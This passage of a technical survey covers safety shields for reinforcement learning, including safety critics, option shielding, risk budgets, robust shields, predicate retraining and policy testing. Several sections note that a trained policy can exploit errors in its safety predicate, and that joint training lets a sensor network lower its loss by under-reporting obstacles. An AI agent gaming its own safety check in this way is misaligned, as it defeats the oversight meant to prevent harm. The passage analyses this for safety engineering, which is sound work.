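With γ_safe = 0.9, the crash has a value of 1, braking in the seventh second has a value of 0.9, braking in the sixth 0.81, and the fatal acceleration in the fifth 0.73. A shield that blocks actions with values above 0.1 would stop that acceleration.

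Because of the discount, these values are not probabilities. All three actions lead to a certain crash, but if the crash were 22 or more steps away, its value would be below 0.1 and the action would pass the shield. Raising γ_safe to 0.99 would let the shield catch certain crashes up to about 230 steps away. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a related critic to predict harm, notes that discounting and approximation errors make the learned value a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

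The result also depends on which policy chooses a′. When the car is 10 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, it can stop only if it brakes immediately. If the next action is random, the car has at least a two-thirds chance of crashing. A critic trained on random driving would therefore rate the fourth acceleration as very dangerous, although a careful driver could make it safely. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on a policy that gives zero probability to any action the critic rates above the threshold.

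Training the critic still requires examples of failure, so the agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation. It then learns a new task while the critic restricts its actions. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling, this method led to substantially fewer failures on the new task than standard methods did. The method relies on the new task having dangers like those in the practice task.

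An agent that optimises reward tends to find actions whose risk the critic underestimates. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) therefore trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that errors are more likely to make the agent too cautious than too reckless.

### Predicting failure within a fixed horizon

A critic can also learn directly from labelled recordings, without passing estimates from each state back to the one before. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a classifier on states from a simulated four-legged robot, each labelled by whether the robot fell within the next H steps. A slight scuff of the foot may lead to a fall several steps later. Unsafe examples count for less in training if the fall came late, because its link to the earlier state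 is less certain.

Ju and colleagues train an ensemble of these classifiers and average the predictions of its most pessimistic members. A filter then adjusts each action as little as possible to stop the predicted safety from falling too fast. The robot fell less often under random pushes, noisy actions and changes of terrain, and its return stayed competitive. Classifiers with longer horizons caught more delayed failures, but they were harder to train and could become too cautious when conditions changed.

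Falls become rare as the robot improves, so Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of each batch from each store. This keeps the classifier able to recognize falls, but it also distorts its probability estimates. If 1% of the examples are unsafe and half of each batch comes from the unsafe store, the classifier will estimate a risk of about 50% for a state whose true risk is 1%. A designer would have to correct for the sampling before using the output as P(safe|s,a).

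### Judging whole manoeuvres

Ascari and colleagues extend the soft shield from single actions to options. An option is a course of action that lasts several steps, with its own rule for choosing each step and condition for stopping. In their simulated city, the agent has four options: driving to the next intersection to the left, right, up or down. Their method, probabilistic option shielding, estimates the probability that the agent can complete a whole option safely.

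They define an option's safety as the expected product of P(safe|s,a) over its steps. If β(s′) is the probability that option o ends on reaching state s′, then

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}_{a,s'}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

If the option ends at s′, its safety is that of the current step alone. If it continues, the formula multiplies the current step's safety by the safety of the rest. For example, if the predicate assigns 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 to an option's three steps, then working backwards, the option's safety is 0.9 before the last step, 0.855 before the second and 0.846 at the start, whereas a one-step shield would use only the first step's value of 0.99.

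The critic learns this value without a model of the environment. After each step of an option, it computes the target

$$y_t = P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\big[\beta(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta(s_{t+1}))\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s_{t+1},o)\big]$$

and moves its estimate for state s_t and option o part of the way towards y_t. The soft shield then applies these estimates to options as it would to single actions.

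This setup avoids two problems of the critic in *Learning to be Safe*. It needs no discount because every option ends within a fixed number of steps, and Ascari and colleagues prove that the exact recursion then converges to a single solution. That solution also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, because each option fixes what the agent does until the option ends, so the agent can learn from data from any earlier policy.

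However, the estimate ignores what happens after the option ends. An option that drives the car to within one metre of the wall at 4 m/s would count as perfectly safe by this definition. The designer therefore has to choose options that end in states with a safe way to continue, such as a standstill.

Multiplying the safety probabilities of each step also assumes that the steps' risks are independent once the path is known. If the agent spends five steps near one blurry object that has a 0.1 chance of being a pedestrian, the product is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The true probability of staying safe may be close to 0.9, because the uncertainty at all five steps is about the same object. The shield would then favour short options over equally safe long ones.

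The experiments used the same two city maps as the penalty baseline. Half the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians occupied cells on the shortest route. On the large map, which had 43 by 43 cells, a safe route required a long detour. The small map had 23 by 23 cells and was stochastic, so the agent sometimes had to repeat its last move. An agent that tries to turn away just before reaching a pedestrian may therefore hit the pedestrian anyway, and a one-step shield cannot prevent this. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and Ascari and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

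| Comparison | Fewer violations, pretrained critic | Fewer violations, critic trained online |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic map, one-step soft shield | 98% | 75% |
| Stochastic map, options with a Lagrange multiplier | 99% | 80% |
| Stochastic map, options with a penalty per violation | 99% | 79% |
| Large map, options with no safety method | Near-zero violations | 87% |
| Large map, options with a Lagrange multiplier | Near-zero violations | 83% |

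All the agents on the stochastic map learned to reach the goal almost optimally, so giving up on the task does not explain these differences. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal, so comparing violations there would mean little.

The agent with the option shield also makes fewer, larger decisions than the agent with the one-step shield, which could explain part of the 98% and 75% figures. But the agents with a multiplier or a penalty used the same options, and the agent with the option shield still had about 80% fewer violations than either of them when its critic trained online. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the critic.

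The online results are the better guide for a designer without a simulator, because the violation counts for the pretrained critic cover only the policy's own training run and so probably exclude violations during pretraining. Training with an online neural critic took 156 seconds per 100,000 steps on the large map, compared with 182 for the one-step shield, and 193 seconds on the stochastic map, compared with 126.

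Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and they wrote the options by hand. Their results therefore show that a longer horizon helps when the one-step predicate is right, but not how well the method works when the predicate is wrong. The critic would learn the predicate's errors. For example, if the predicate gives one safe cell on a street a safety of 0, the critic will learn that every option through that cell is unsafe.

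### Giving the agent a risk budget

A critic rates each action, but limiting the risk of each action separately does not cap the total risk, as in the earlier example with a 0.1 risk at each of four steps. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses this by adding a risk budget, x, to the state. The budget is the expected cost that the agent may still incur, and it starts at the limit for the whole episode.

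The policy proposes a probability for each action, together with a share of the budget, y, that the action may use. A learned critic Q_b(s,a) estimates the lowest expected cost that the agent can achieve after taking action a. The shield then works as follows:

1. It raises any proposed y that is below Q_b(s,a) to that value, so that the policy cannot claim that an action costs less than the critic estimates.
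2. It averages the y values over the proposed action probabilities to get ȳ.
3. If ȳ is within the budget, it leaves the policy alone. Otherwise it mixes in the action b with the lowest estimated cost.

Ignoring discounting, the probability of switching to b is

$$\lambda = \frac{\bar y - x}{\bar y - Q_b(s,b)}$$

In the one-state example, suppose the policy proposes an even split between the cautious and risky actions, and the budget is 0.1 expected violations. The cautious action has 0 expected violations and the risky one has 0.7, so ȳ = 0.35 and λ = 0.25/0.35 = 0.71. The probability of the risky action falls from 0.5 to 0.14, which meets the budget exactly. A hard shield could only allow or block the risky action.

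After each step, the budget becomes

$$x' = y - Q_b(s,a) + Q_b(s')$$

where Q_b(s′) is the lowest achievable cost from the new state. The agent keeps whatever it reserved beyond the minimum for its action, and the minimum itself adjusts to where the agent ended up. In the four-step problem with a total budget of 0.1, taking the dangerous action once uses up the whole budget. The shield then allows only harmless actions, and the total risk stays at 0.1.

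Implementations should use a maximum in step 1, as in the formal definition of the shield. The paper's description of the implementation uses a minimum there, which would allow the policy's stated cost to be lower than the critic's estimate.

The guarantee depends on the critic's error, Δ, which is the largest difference between Q_b and the true minimum cost over all states and actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shielded policy that starts with a large enough budget x₀ has an expected cost of at most

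$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds up to 2 to the cost. The paper states the margin slightly differently in two other places, which would give 1.98 and 1.02 for the same numbers, but in every version it is proportional to Δ.

This condition is hard for a neural network to meet, because Δ is the worst error anywhere. A critic can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a state that rarely came up in training. The bound is also weakest early in training, when the critic has learned little. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest starting with a budget below the real limit to leave room for the error, but the designer would need to know roughly how large the error is.

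The method was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. In two running tasks with a speed limit, the average cost never exceeded the cost limit of 10. In two circling tasks, it stayed within the limit after a short initial period. In two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 5, the average cost was mostly within the limit, but some runs went over. Of the rival methods, only PPO-Saute stayed safe in the navigation tasks, but it earned almost no reward.

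Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy, but their proof covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome. Their safety guarantee limits only the average cost, so it does not suit hazards where a single violation is intolerable.

### Shields for a range of possible dynamics

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses a budget, but it replaces the learned critic with a calculation whose error has a statistical limit. It treats the choice of transition probabilities within its learned ranges as the move of an adversary. The highest risk that the agent cannot avoid from state s is then

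$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu}\big[\beta(s')\big]$$

where μ runs over all the transition probabilities that the ranges allow for action a. β is 1 in any state where a violation has already occurred. The agent picks an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state, which must be at least β for that state. The shield allows the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no more than the current budget.

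Suppose the car reaches a point where it will crash only if its brakes fail, and the requirement allows a 6% chance of a crash. The brakes have failed in 5 out of 100 trials, so a shield that uses the 5% estimate would let the car continue. A robust shield would not let it continue, because the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, and the upper end is above the 6% limit. After 10,000 trials with 500 failures, the upper end would be below 5.5%, and the robust shield would also let the car continue.

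The paper proves that its shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows it meets the safety requirement for all transition probabilities in the ranges. It also proves that the shield is optimal, meaning that for every policy that is safe across the ranges, the shield allows some policy that earns at least as much reward. If the program computes β only approximately, this holds up to a small loss. The optimality proof requires that any simplification of the state still lets one reconstruct what happened in the full environment.

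Optimality here is relative to the probability ranges, so a policy that is safe in the real environment can still be forbidden if it would be unsafe under other probabilities in those ranges. In the brake example, the shield wrongly stops the car after 100 trials if the true failure rate is 5%. This loss disappears as the ranges narrow, but the bound on it for a finite number of samples can be very loose, because the paper's general formula for one term grows exponentially with the number of states.

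### What more samples change

If each interval has probability τ of missing the true value and there are ψ transitions to estimate, then all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least 1 − ψτ, and the soundness guarantee holds with the same confidence.

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula, so a shield built on ten samples per action carries the same confidence as one built on 20,000. More samples do make the intervals narrower. The width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. With too few samples, the intervals are so wide that no policy meets the requirement under the worst case, and the method cannot build a shield, as happened in a slippery version of Pacman.

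All the intervals have to be correct at once, so they must be wider in larger environments. An environment with 100 states and five actions has up to 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000 possible transitions. For 95% overall confidence, each interval can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, which makes it about 2.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

No number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. If an action has never led into the wall in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval still allows a probability of up to 0.37%. The designer has to know in advance which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Under that assumption, enough samples will bring the upper limit for an unseen transition below the minimum, which rules the transition out at that confidence level.

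The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever the method could build them, and their rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples increased. Shields built on single best estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. However, the evaluation used only 15 episodes for each of three runs. Even if all 45 were safe, the true rate of safe episodes could plausibly be as low as 92%. The proof is therefore better evidence for the guarantee than the experiments.

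The samples came from a simulator, which let the program try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A designer without a simulator would need past records with the same coverage.

### Unknown dynamics and a wrong safety formula

The ranges account for uncertainty about what an action will do, but not for mistakes about what counts as a violation, because the method takes the safety formula as given. If the car's formula only prohibits touching the wall, the shield will keep the risk of hitting the wall below the limit for any braking behavior within the ranges, but it will also let the car drive through a pedestrian crossing at full speed. More braking data would make the shield more precise about the wall but would not reveal that the formula omits the crossing.

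The same applies to a state that the shield gets wrong, since the method assumes that the shield always has the system's correct safety-relevant state. The method also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same after sampling. If the road ices over, the true failure rate of the brakes may fall outside its interval. Re-estimating the intervals during training would help with that, but not with the crossing.

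Logical look-ahead and option shielding share this limitation because both build their longer view from the one-step rules. A critic that learns from recorded failures can avoid it. If someone records a collision at the crossing as a failure, the critic in *Learning to be Safe* will learn to avoid approaching the crossing, even though nobody wrote a rule about crossings. It can learn this only after a collision has happened and someone has recognised it as a failure.

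## Correcting the safety predicate while the policy trains

Each training step that someone labels safe or unsafe tests the predicate as well as the policy. Retraining the predicate on these labels can fix mistakes that nobody foresaw. However, the agent's choices and the shield's blocks determine which steps get labeled, so careless retraining can make the predicate worse.

### How an accurate predicate goes stale

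Suppose a predicate for a simulated car is right in 99% of slow-driving states and 80% of fast ones. An untrained car drives fast in 10% of states, so the predicate's overall accuracy is 97.1%. If the trained car drives fast in 70% of states, accuracy falls to 85.7%, although the predicate hasn't changed.

More labels from fast driving would help, but a hard shield prevents the policy from ever collecting some of them. For example, a shield might require an action's estimated safety to be at least 0.9, where the estimate is the share of the action's past trials that were safe.

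| Action | True safety | First four trials | Estimate | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.95 | 3 safe, 1 violation | 0.75 | The shield blocks it, so the estimate stays at 0.75 |
| Shortcut | 0.50 | 4 safe | 1.00 | The agent uses it until a violation brings the estimate down |

The detour meets the requirement, but it has a 19% chance of at least one violation in four trials, and a single violation blocks it permanently. A violation on the shortcut corrects the mistake about it after two more trials on average.

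Updating the estimates after every trial adds to the false alarms. Even if the detour's first four trials are all safe, a violation in any of the next five would bring its estimate below 0.9. Altogether, the shield has a 37% chance of blocking the detour for good within nine trials. The agent can't correct an estimate that falls too low, because the shield stops it from trying that action again. It keeps testing actions whose estimates are too high, so false alarms come to make up more of the predicate's errors. A soft shield reduces this problem because the agent still sometimes tries actions with low estimates.

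### Why the policy's loss must not change the predicate

It might seem simpler to train the policy and the predicate together on the safety loss. In the driving example, P(safe|accelerate) is 1 − 0.9o, where o is the obstacle probability that the sensor reports. For a car that always accelerates, the loss is

$$L = -\log(1 - 0.9\,o)$$

With o = 0.8, the loss is 1.27. The car could reduce it by braking more often, but the sensor network could also reduce it to 0.09 by outputting o = 0.1. The second change sacrifices no reward, but the car remains just as likely to crash.

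The reward has a similar effect. The term log P(safe|s,a) drops out of the shielded policy gradient only if the predicate is fixed. A soft shield adds this term to the action's score, so if the predicate is trained too, the reward raises the term and the score at the same rate. In the one-state example, that rate is 1.60 at the start of training, so the reward alone would train the predicate to classify the risky action as safe.

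Yang and colleagues avoid both problems in PLPG by training the sensors on labelled images and then freezing them. Frozen sensors cannot adapt to new states. To keep them learning, a designer needs a separate loss that depends on labels of what happened. Han and colleagues store violation labels in a separate buffer and train the predicate for 1,000 gradient updates every 1,000 steps. They freeze the predicate while the policy updates. If the two networks share image-processing layers, the program must also stop the policy's gradient from changing those layers.

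In the picture Sudoku task, blocked moves produce no labels, but all the preconditions rely on the same digit recognition. If the network misreads a 4 as a 1 and blocks a legal move, labels from moves elsewhere on the board may still correct the reading. Han and colleagues illustrate this sharing by training on a single recorded violation. Their method made four related actions less likely, while a Lagrangian version of PPO affected only the recorded action.

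### When the rule holds but the symbols change meaning

Even with separate labels, the network may not learn what the designer intended. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) describes reasoning shortcuts, in which a network predicts the right labels and satisfies the rule, but its symbols have the wrong meanings.

In one driving example, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights, and red lights as pedestrians, still makes the car stop whenever it should. More "stop" or "go" labels will not reveal the swap, even if they cover every combination of pedestrians and lights. The swap shows up when the rule changes. If an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency, the same network will let it drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

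Marconato and colleagues count how many such mistakes a rule permits. There are four combinations of pedestrian and red light, and three of them mean "stop". A network could map each of these three combinations to any of the three without changing any decision. That allows 27 mappings, and 26 of them are wrong. If each combination required a different decision, every wrong mapping would change a decision.

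That analysis covers networks trained on labelled decisions, but violation labels leave the same ambiguity when a rule treats two hazards alike. The safety loss constrains the network even less, because it uses no labels and is lowest when the network predicts no hazards.

The direct remedy is to have people label the symbols themselves, starting with those that must stay distinct, such as pedestrians and red lights. The network's confidence is a poor guide to which images need labels, because networks tend to be confident even about symbols they have confused. This is partly because many designs treat the symbols as independent. If a network cannot distinguish between a pedestrian and a red light, it should give each a probability of 0.5 and "neither" a probability of 0. Independent outputs of 0.5 give "neither" a probability of 0.25, which wrongly implies that it might be safe to go, so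 training favours a confident guess instead.

The bears method trains an ensemble of networks, usually five to ten, with an extra loss that encourages them to give the symbols different meanings that still fit the labels. The networks then disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, which the rule distinguishes from the other symbols. According to Marconato and colleagues, asking people to label the symbols with the most disagreement fixes shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing symbols by a single network's uncertainty.

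### Updating the shield from experience

The detour example suggests that a shield should sometimes let the agent try actions it would normally block. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test this idea. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The default version works as follows:

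1. From the transitions seen so far, the program estimates a range for each transition probability.
2. For each action, it computes the agent's best chance of staying safe for 100 steps under the worst probabilities in those ranges.
3. The shield allows actions with at least a 0.95 chance. If there are none, it allows those within 0.01 of the safest.
4. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes. At each step, it takes the best allowed action with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it picks at random from all the actions, including blocked ones.
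5. The program adds the new transitions to its counts and returns to step 1.

In most of the five simulated environments, this led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random exploration to allowed actions, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two environments, this kept the agent from finding better routes.

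However, unshielded exploration leaves the agent unprotected at some point in nearly every 100-step episode. The chance that it never picks at random in that many steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Brorholt and colleagues point out that their shield does not distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data, but the probability ranges can be used to tell them apart. With a risk limit of 20%, an action whose risk is between 10% and 30% might turn out to be acceptable, while one between 25% and 30% would not. A designer could limit unshielded exploration to actions that might be acceptable, which would avoid many pointless violations. Brorholt and colleagues suggest, as future work, favouring under-explored actions.

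They also varied how often the shield was updated. Each cell in the table below gives the final policy's reward and its probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 runs.

| Task | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
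| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In the aircraft task, where the agent has to avoid another plane, more frequent updates made the final policy less safe. The agent finds an imperfect route early and visits it often, so the estimated range for that route's risk narrows. Less familiar routes keep wide ranges and look worse under pessimistic assumptions, so the shield later holds the agent to the first route even if a safer one exists. This is the same detour problem, and it explains how a pessimistic shield can lead to a riskier policy. All the aircraft results exceed the 5% risk that the shield was meant to allow, because it mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions.

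No single update interval was best for every task. In the gravity task, where the agent collects rewards near a hazard, longer intervals increased the reward, but the longest interval also led to the most unsafe episodes. Each update can temporarily reduce the reward because the agent has to adapt to different restrictions.

### Remembering every mistake

A simpler method corrects only misses, where the predicate allowed a catastrophic action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) adds a table to PPO that stores each state-action pair found to be catastrophic. The shield blocks those pairs from then on, and the table works for any task in the same environment.

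They tested this on a grid where about 94% of episodes had no lava and the rest had it in varying places. The agent received a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into lava and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. With the table, the agent quickly learned the best route. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stay still, probably because repeated large penalties discouraged movement. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

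The guarantee still allows the agent to make each mistake once, so in a world with 500 catastrophic pairs it could have 500 accidents. A table also cannot generalise to states it has not seen, which makes it useless for continuous measurements such as exact speeds. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a learned classifier that can generalise.

The method also depends on knowing which action caused the accident. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the car crashed in the seventh second, while braking, but the fifth acceleration had made the crash inevitable. A program that attributes the crash to the last action would forbid braking there and still allow the fifth acceleration. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives the correct label, and suggest that a simulator or an accident investigator could supply it. Where outcomes are random, a single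 accident could also permanently block an action that is nearly always safe.

### Repairing a specification

Sometimes the mistake in a safety specification is in its assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses specifications that state what the environment is assumed to do and what the system must then guarantee. They are written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic from which a program can build shields efficiently.

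Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and must stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements conflict and the shield has no defined behaviour. The repair has four steps:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed, and the system pauses the agent.
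2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A second program checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it can't, the first program weakens the guarantees too.
4. The system builds a new shield and the agent continues.

Here the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption and then tested them in a mine where that assumption did not hold.

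| Controller | Reward in testing | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | −672 | 0.00 |
| Learned, original shield | −747 | 0.00 |
| Learned, adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 1.00 |

The adaptive shield achieved full compliance with little loss of reward compared with the original shield. But compliance here means meeting the repaired guarantees, so an agent that leaves the water high throughout a methane leak can count as compliant. A person still has to decide whether the repaired guarantees are acceptable.

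Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired guarantees are never stricter than the old ones, so the method can resolve a conflict between rules but cannot add a rule for a danger the designer forgot. Sensor errors could also trigger needless repairs. If a methane sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time, it will do so about once in every 100 high-water steps, and the first of these false alarms would weaken the pumping rule. A designer should confirm the readings before accepting a repair and check that each symbol still means what its name suggests.

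### A procedure for updating the predicate

At each step, the program should log the raw observation, the predicate's output for every action, the base and shielded probabilities, and the proposed and executed actions. It should also log the outcome and the versions of the policy and predicate in use. The raw observations let the designer run a new predicate on old situations.

Labels are expensive, so the designer has to choose which cases to send to people.

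| Cases to label | What they reveal | Suitable for estimating error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation, with the steps before it | Misses, and which action was at fault | No |
| A random sample of allowed actions | How often allowed actions are unsafe | Yes |
| A random sample of blocked proposals | How often blocked actions are safe | Yes |
| Cases where an ensemble disagrees | Unfamiliar states and confused symbols | No |

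Blocked actions are never carried out, so a simulator or a person has to judge what would have happened. If reviewers label a random sample of 200 blocked actions and find that 60 were safe, about 30% of the blocks are false alarms, with a 95% interval of 24% to 37%. Cases chosen because they look difficult are useful for training, but including them in this estimate would exaggerate the error rate.

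The random samples also show when to retrain the predicate. If the predicate implies that 1% of allowed actions are unsafe, a sample of 500 should contain about five. If it contains fifteen, the predicate needs retraining, because chance would produce that many less than once in a thousand samples. Waiting for evidence like this is better than retraining after every violation, since a single violation may be due to chance.

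The designer should set aside some whole episodes for testing before anyone uses them for training. Neighbouring frames are so similar that if an episode were split between the two, a network could do well on the test frames by memorising the training frames. One test set should stay fixed to show whether the new predicate misclassifies cases that the old one got right, and another should come from the latest policy to show whether the predicate is still accurate on the policy's current behaviour. A test set needs unsafe actions that the shield blocked as well as violations. With a hard shield, every unsafe action that the agent executes is one that the predicate missed, so the old predicate would score zero on violations alone. To show with 95% confidence that the predicate misses fewer than 1% of unsafe actions, the designer needs about 300 unsafe test actions, and the predicate has to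 catch all of them.

A new predicate should also flag the actions that caused past violations, unless a reviewer decides that a violation was bad luck. The designer should install the predicate between policy updates, because PPO compares each action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it, and a new predicate changes the shielded probabilities even if the policy's weights stay the same.

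### When to stop training

If each retrained predicate passes the fixed test but still misses many of the latest policy's violations, the policy is probably finding errors in the predicate faster than new labels can correct them. The designer should then pause training, return to an earlier policy and use a stricter shield while investigating. A single severe accident or any doubt about the labels also justifies a pause.

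Training should also stop if the predicate lacks the information it needs. In Car Racing, the rules did not account for the car's inertia, and perfect grass labels would not have fixed that. The designer would have to add the car's speed to the predicate's inputs and rewrite the rules before training again.

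## Testing the trained policy

After training, the designer needs to know how often the policy causes harm. Policy safety can't be used to measure this, because it is computed with the same predicate whose errors the policy may have learned to exploit.

### An independent record of violations

Violations should be counted from data that neither the agent nor the shield used. A simulator stores the position of every object, so in Car Racing a program can check whether the wheels are on grass without using sensor readings. On a physical robot, the record might come from contact sensors, a separate tracking system or people who inspect the result. A second network trained on the same images is a poor choice because it will probably make the same mistakes as the first.

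Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, follow this principle in simulated diabetes care, where an agent recommends insulin and meals. The reward and cost used in training depend on predictions of the patient's blood glucose. They test the agent with clinical measures of the simulated glucose itself, such as the percentage of time it stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

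It is useful to measure harm in more than one way. For one group of patients, adding a shield to PPO with a Lagrange multiplier raised the time glucose stayed in range by 4.5 percentage points, but a standard measure of glucose fluctuation also rose by 4.4 points. Large fluctuations are themselves a risk.

An independent measure can also show that a safety method made a policy less safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares methods by a pessimistic estimate of their true cost. On one navigation task, two versions of inverse constrained reinforcement learning had costs of 72 and 78, compared with 51 for SAC, a standard algorithm. On another task, the same two versions reduced the cost by 54% and 87%.

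### Violations during and after training

Violations during training show how much harm learning causes, but their number can differ greatly from the number committed by the final policy, which shows what to expect in use. In the simulated flights of *Safety Filtering While Training*, agents trained without a filter violated the constraints in most training steps, yet no policy violated them when tested with the filter on.

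Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, measure the excess cost during training as

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt$$

where Ĉ(t) is the average cost per episode after t training steps, d is the limit, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0.5 means that the cost was over the limit by half the limit on average. In a task where a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit, three of the four methods compared went over the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. One of them, P3O, had a value above 1. It also learned faster than the two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so a designer with a simulator might still prefer it.

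This measure ignores violations within the limit. If every violation damages a machine, the designer should report the total count as well.

The final test should use the policy exactly as it will run in deployment. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that agents that keep exploring after they have finished learning may still violate safety. If the deployed agent will always take its most probable action, the agent should do the same during testing, with the network's weights frozen.

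### The test grid

A single low violation rate could be due to the policy, the shield or an easy environment. To separate these causes, the designer can test the policy with the shield on and off, in familiar and shifted environments, and with three versions of the predicate: as trained, with added noise, and with one rule removed. Only eight of the twelve combinations are distinct, because the predicate has no effect when the shield is off.

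| Shield and predicate | Familiar environment | Shifted environment |
|---|---|---|
| On, predicate as trained | How safe the whole system is in the conditions it trained for | Whether that safety carries over to new conditions |
| On, predicate with added noise | How much sensor error the system tolerates | Whether noise does more harm when conditions are also new |
| On, one rule removed | How much the system relies on that rule | Whether the policy avoids that hazard by itself in new conditions |
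| Off | What the policy has learned about safety | Whether what it learned carries over |

An agent trained without any safety method should take the same tests. On two CRAX tasks at the easiest level, ordinary PPO ended within the cost limit even though it ignored costs, so meeting the limit on those tasks is not evidence that a safety method works.

A shield can be harmful in new conditions. Kwon and colleagues tested a shield with fixed rules for glucose and insulin levels, and it often gave worse results than no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, and the cycle repeated. A shield that predicted each patient's response did better in most cases. It raised time in the target glucose range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that benefited most. It could do little for a very poor policy, because it only reweighted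 the policy's own action probabilities.

Noise tests should cover several error rates and test missed dangers and false warnings separately. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gave a language model agent false danger warnings in five small grid worlds. In two of them, performance was unaffected at every noise level up to 50%. In a third, Boat Race, performance collapsed when the false-warning rate was 5% and recovered at higher rates. The paper suggests that a few false warnings misled the agent, while many taught it to distrust isolated ones. A test at 20% alone would have missed the problem. The noise should also include errors that last for several steps, since real sensor errors tend to cluster.

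When the designer removes a rule, the independent record must still include violations of it. Suppose a car hits pedestrians in 1 out of 1,000 episodes with the shield on and 50 with it off. If removing the pedestrian rule raises the count to 48, that rule was preventing nearly all the collisions. If the count stays at 1, the policy probably learned to avoid pedestrians itself, or another rule also covers them. This test shows what happens if a rule fails after training. To find out what happens if the designer never thought of the rule, the designer has to train the policy without it too.

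### Familiar and shifted environments

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents in two kinds of new environment. In the first, which the paper treats as a structural shift, goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in testing. The probability of a test position x is proportional to exp(αd(x,c)), where d(x,c) is its distance from the centre c and α here sets the severity of the shift. In the second, milder test, the agent has to run at speeds that it did not train on but that belong to the same family of tasks.

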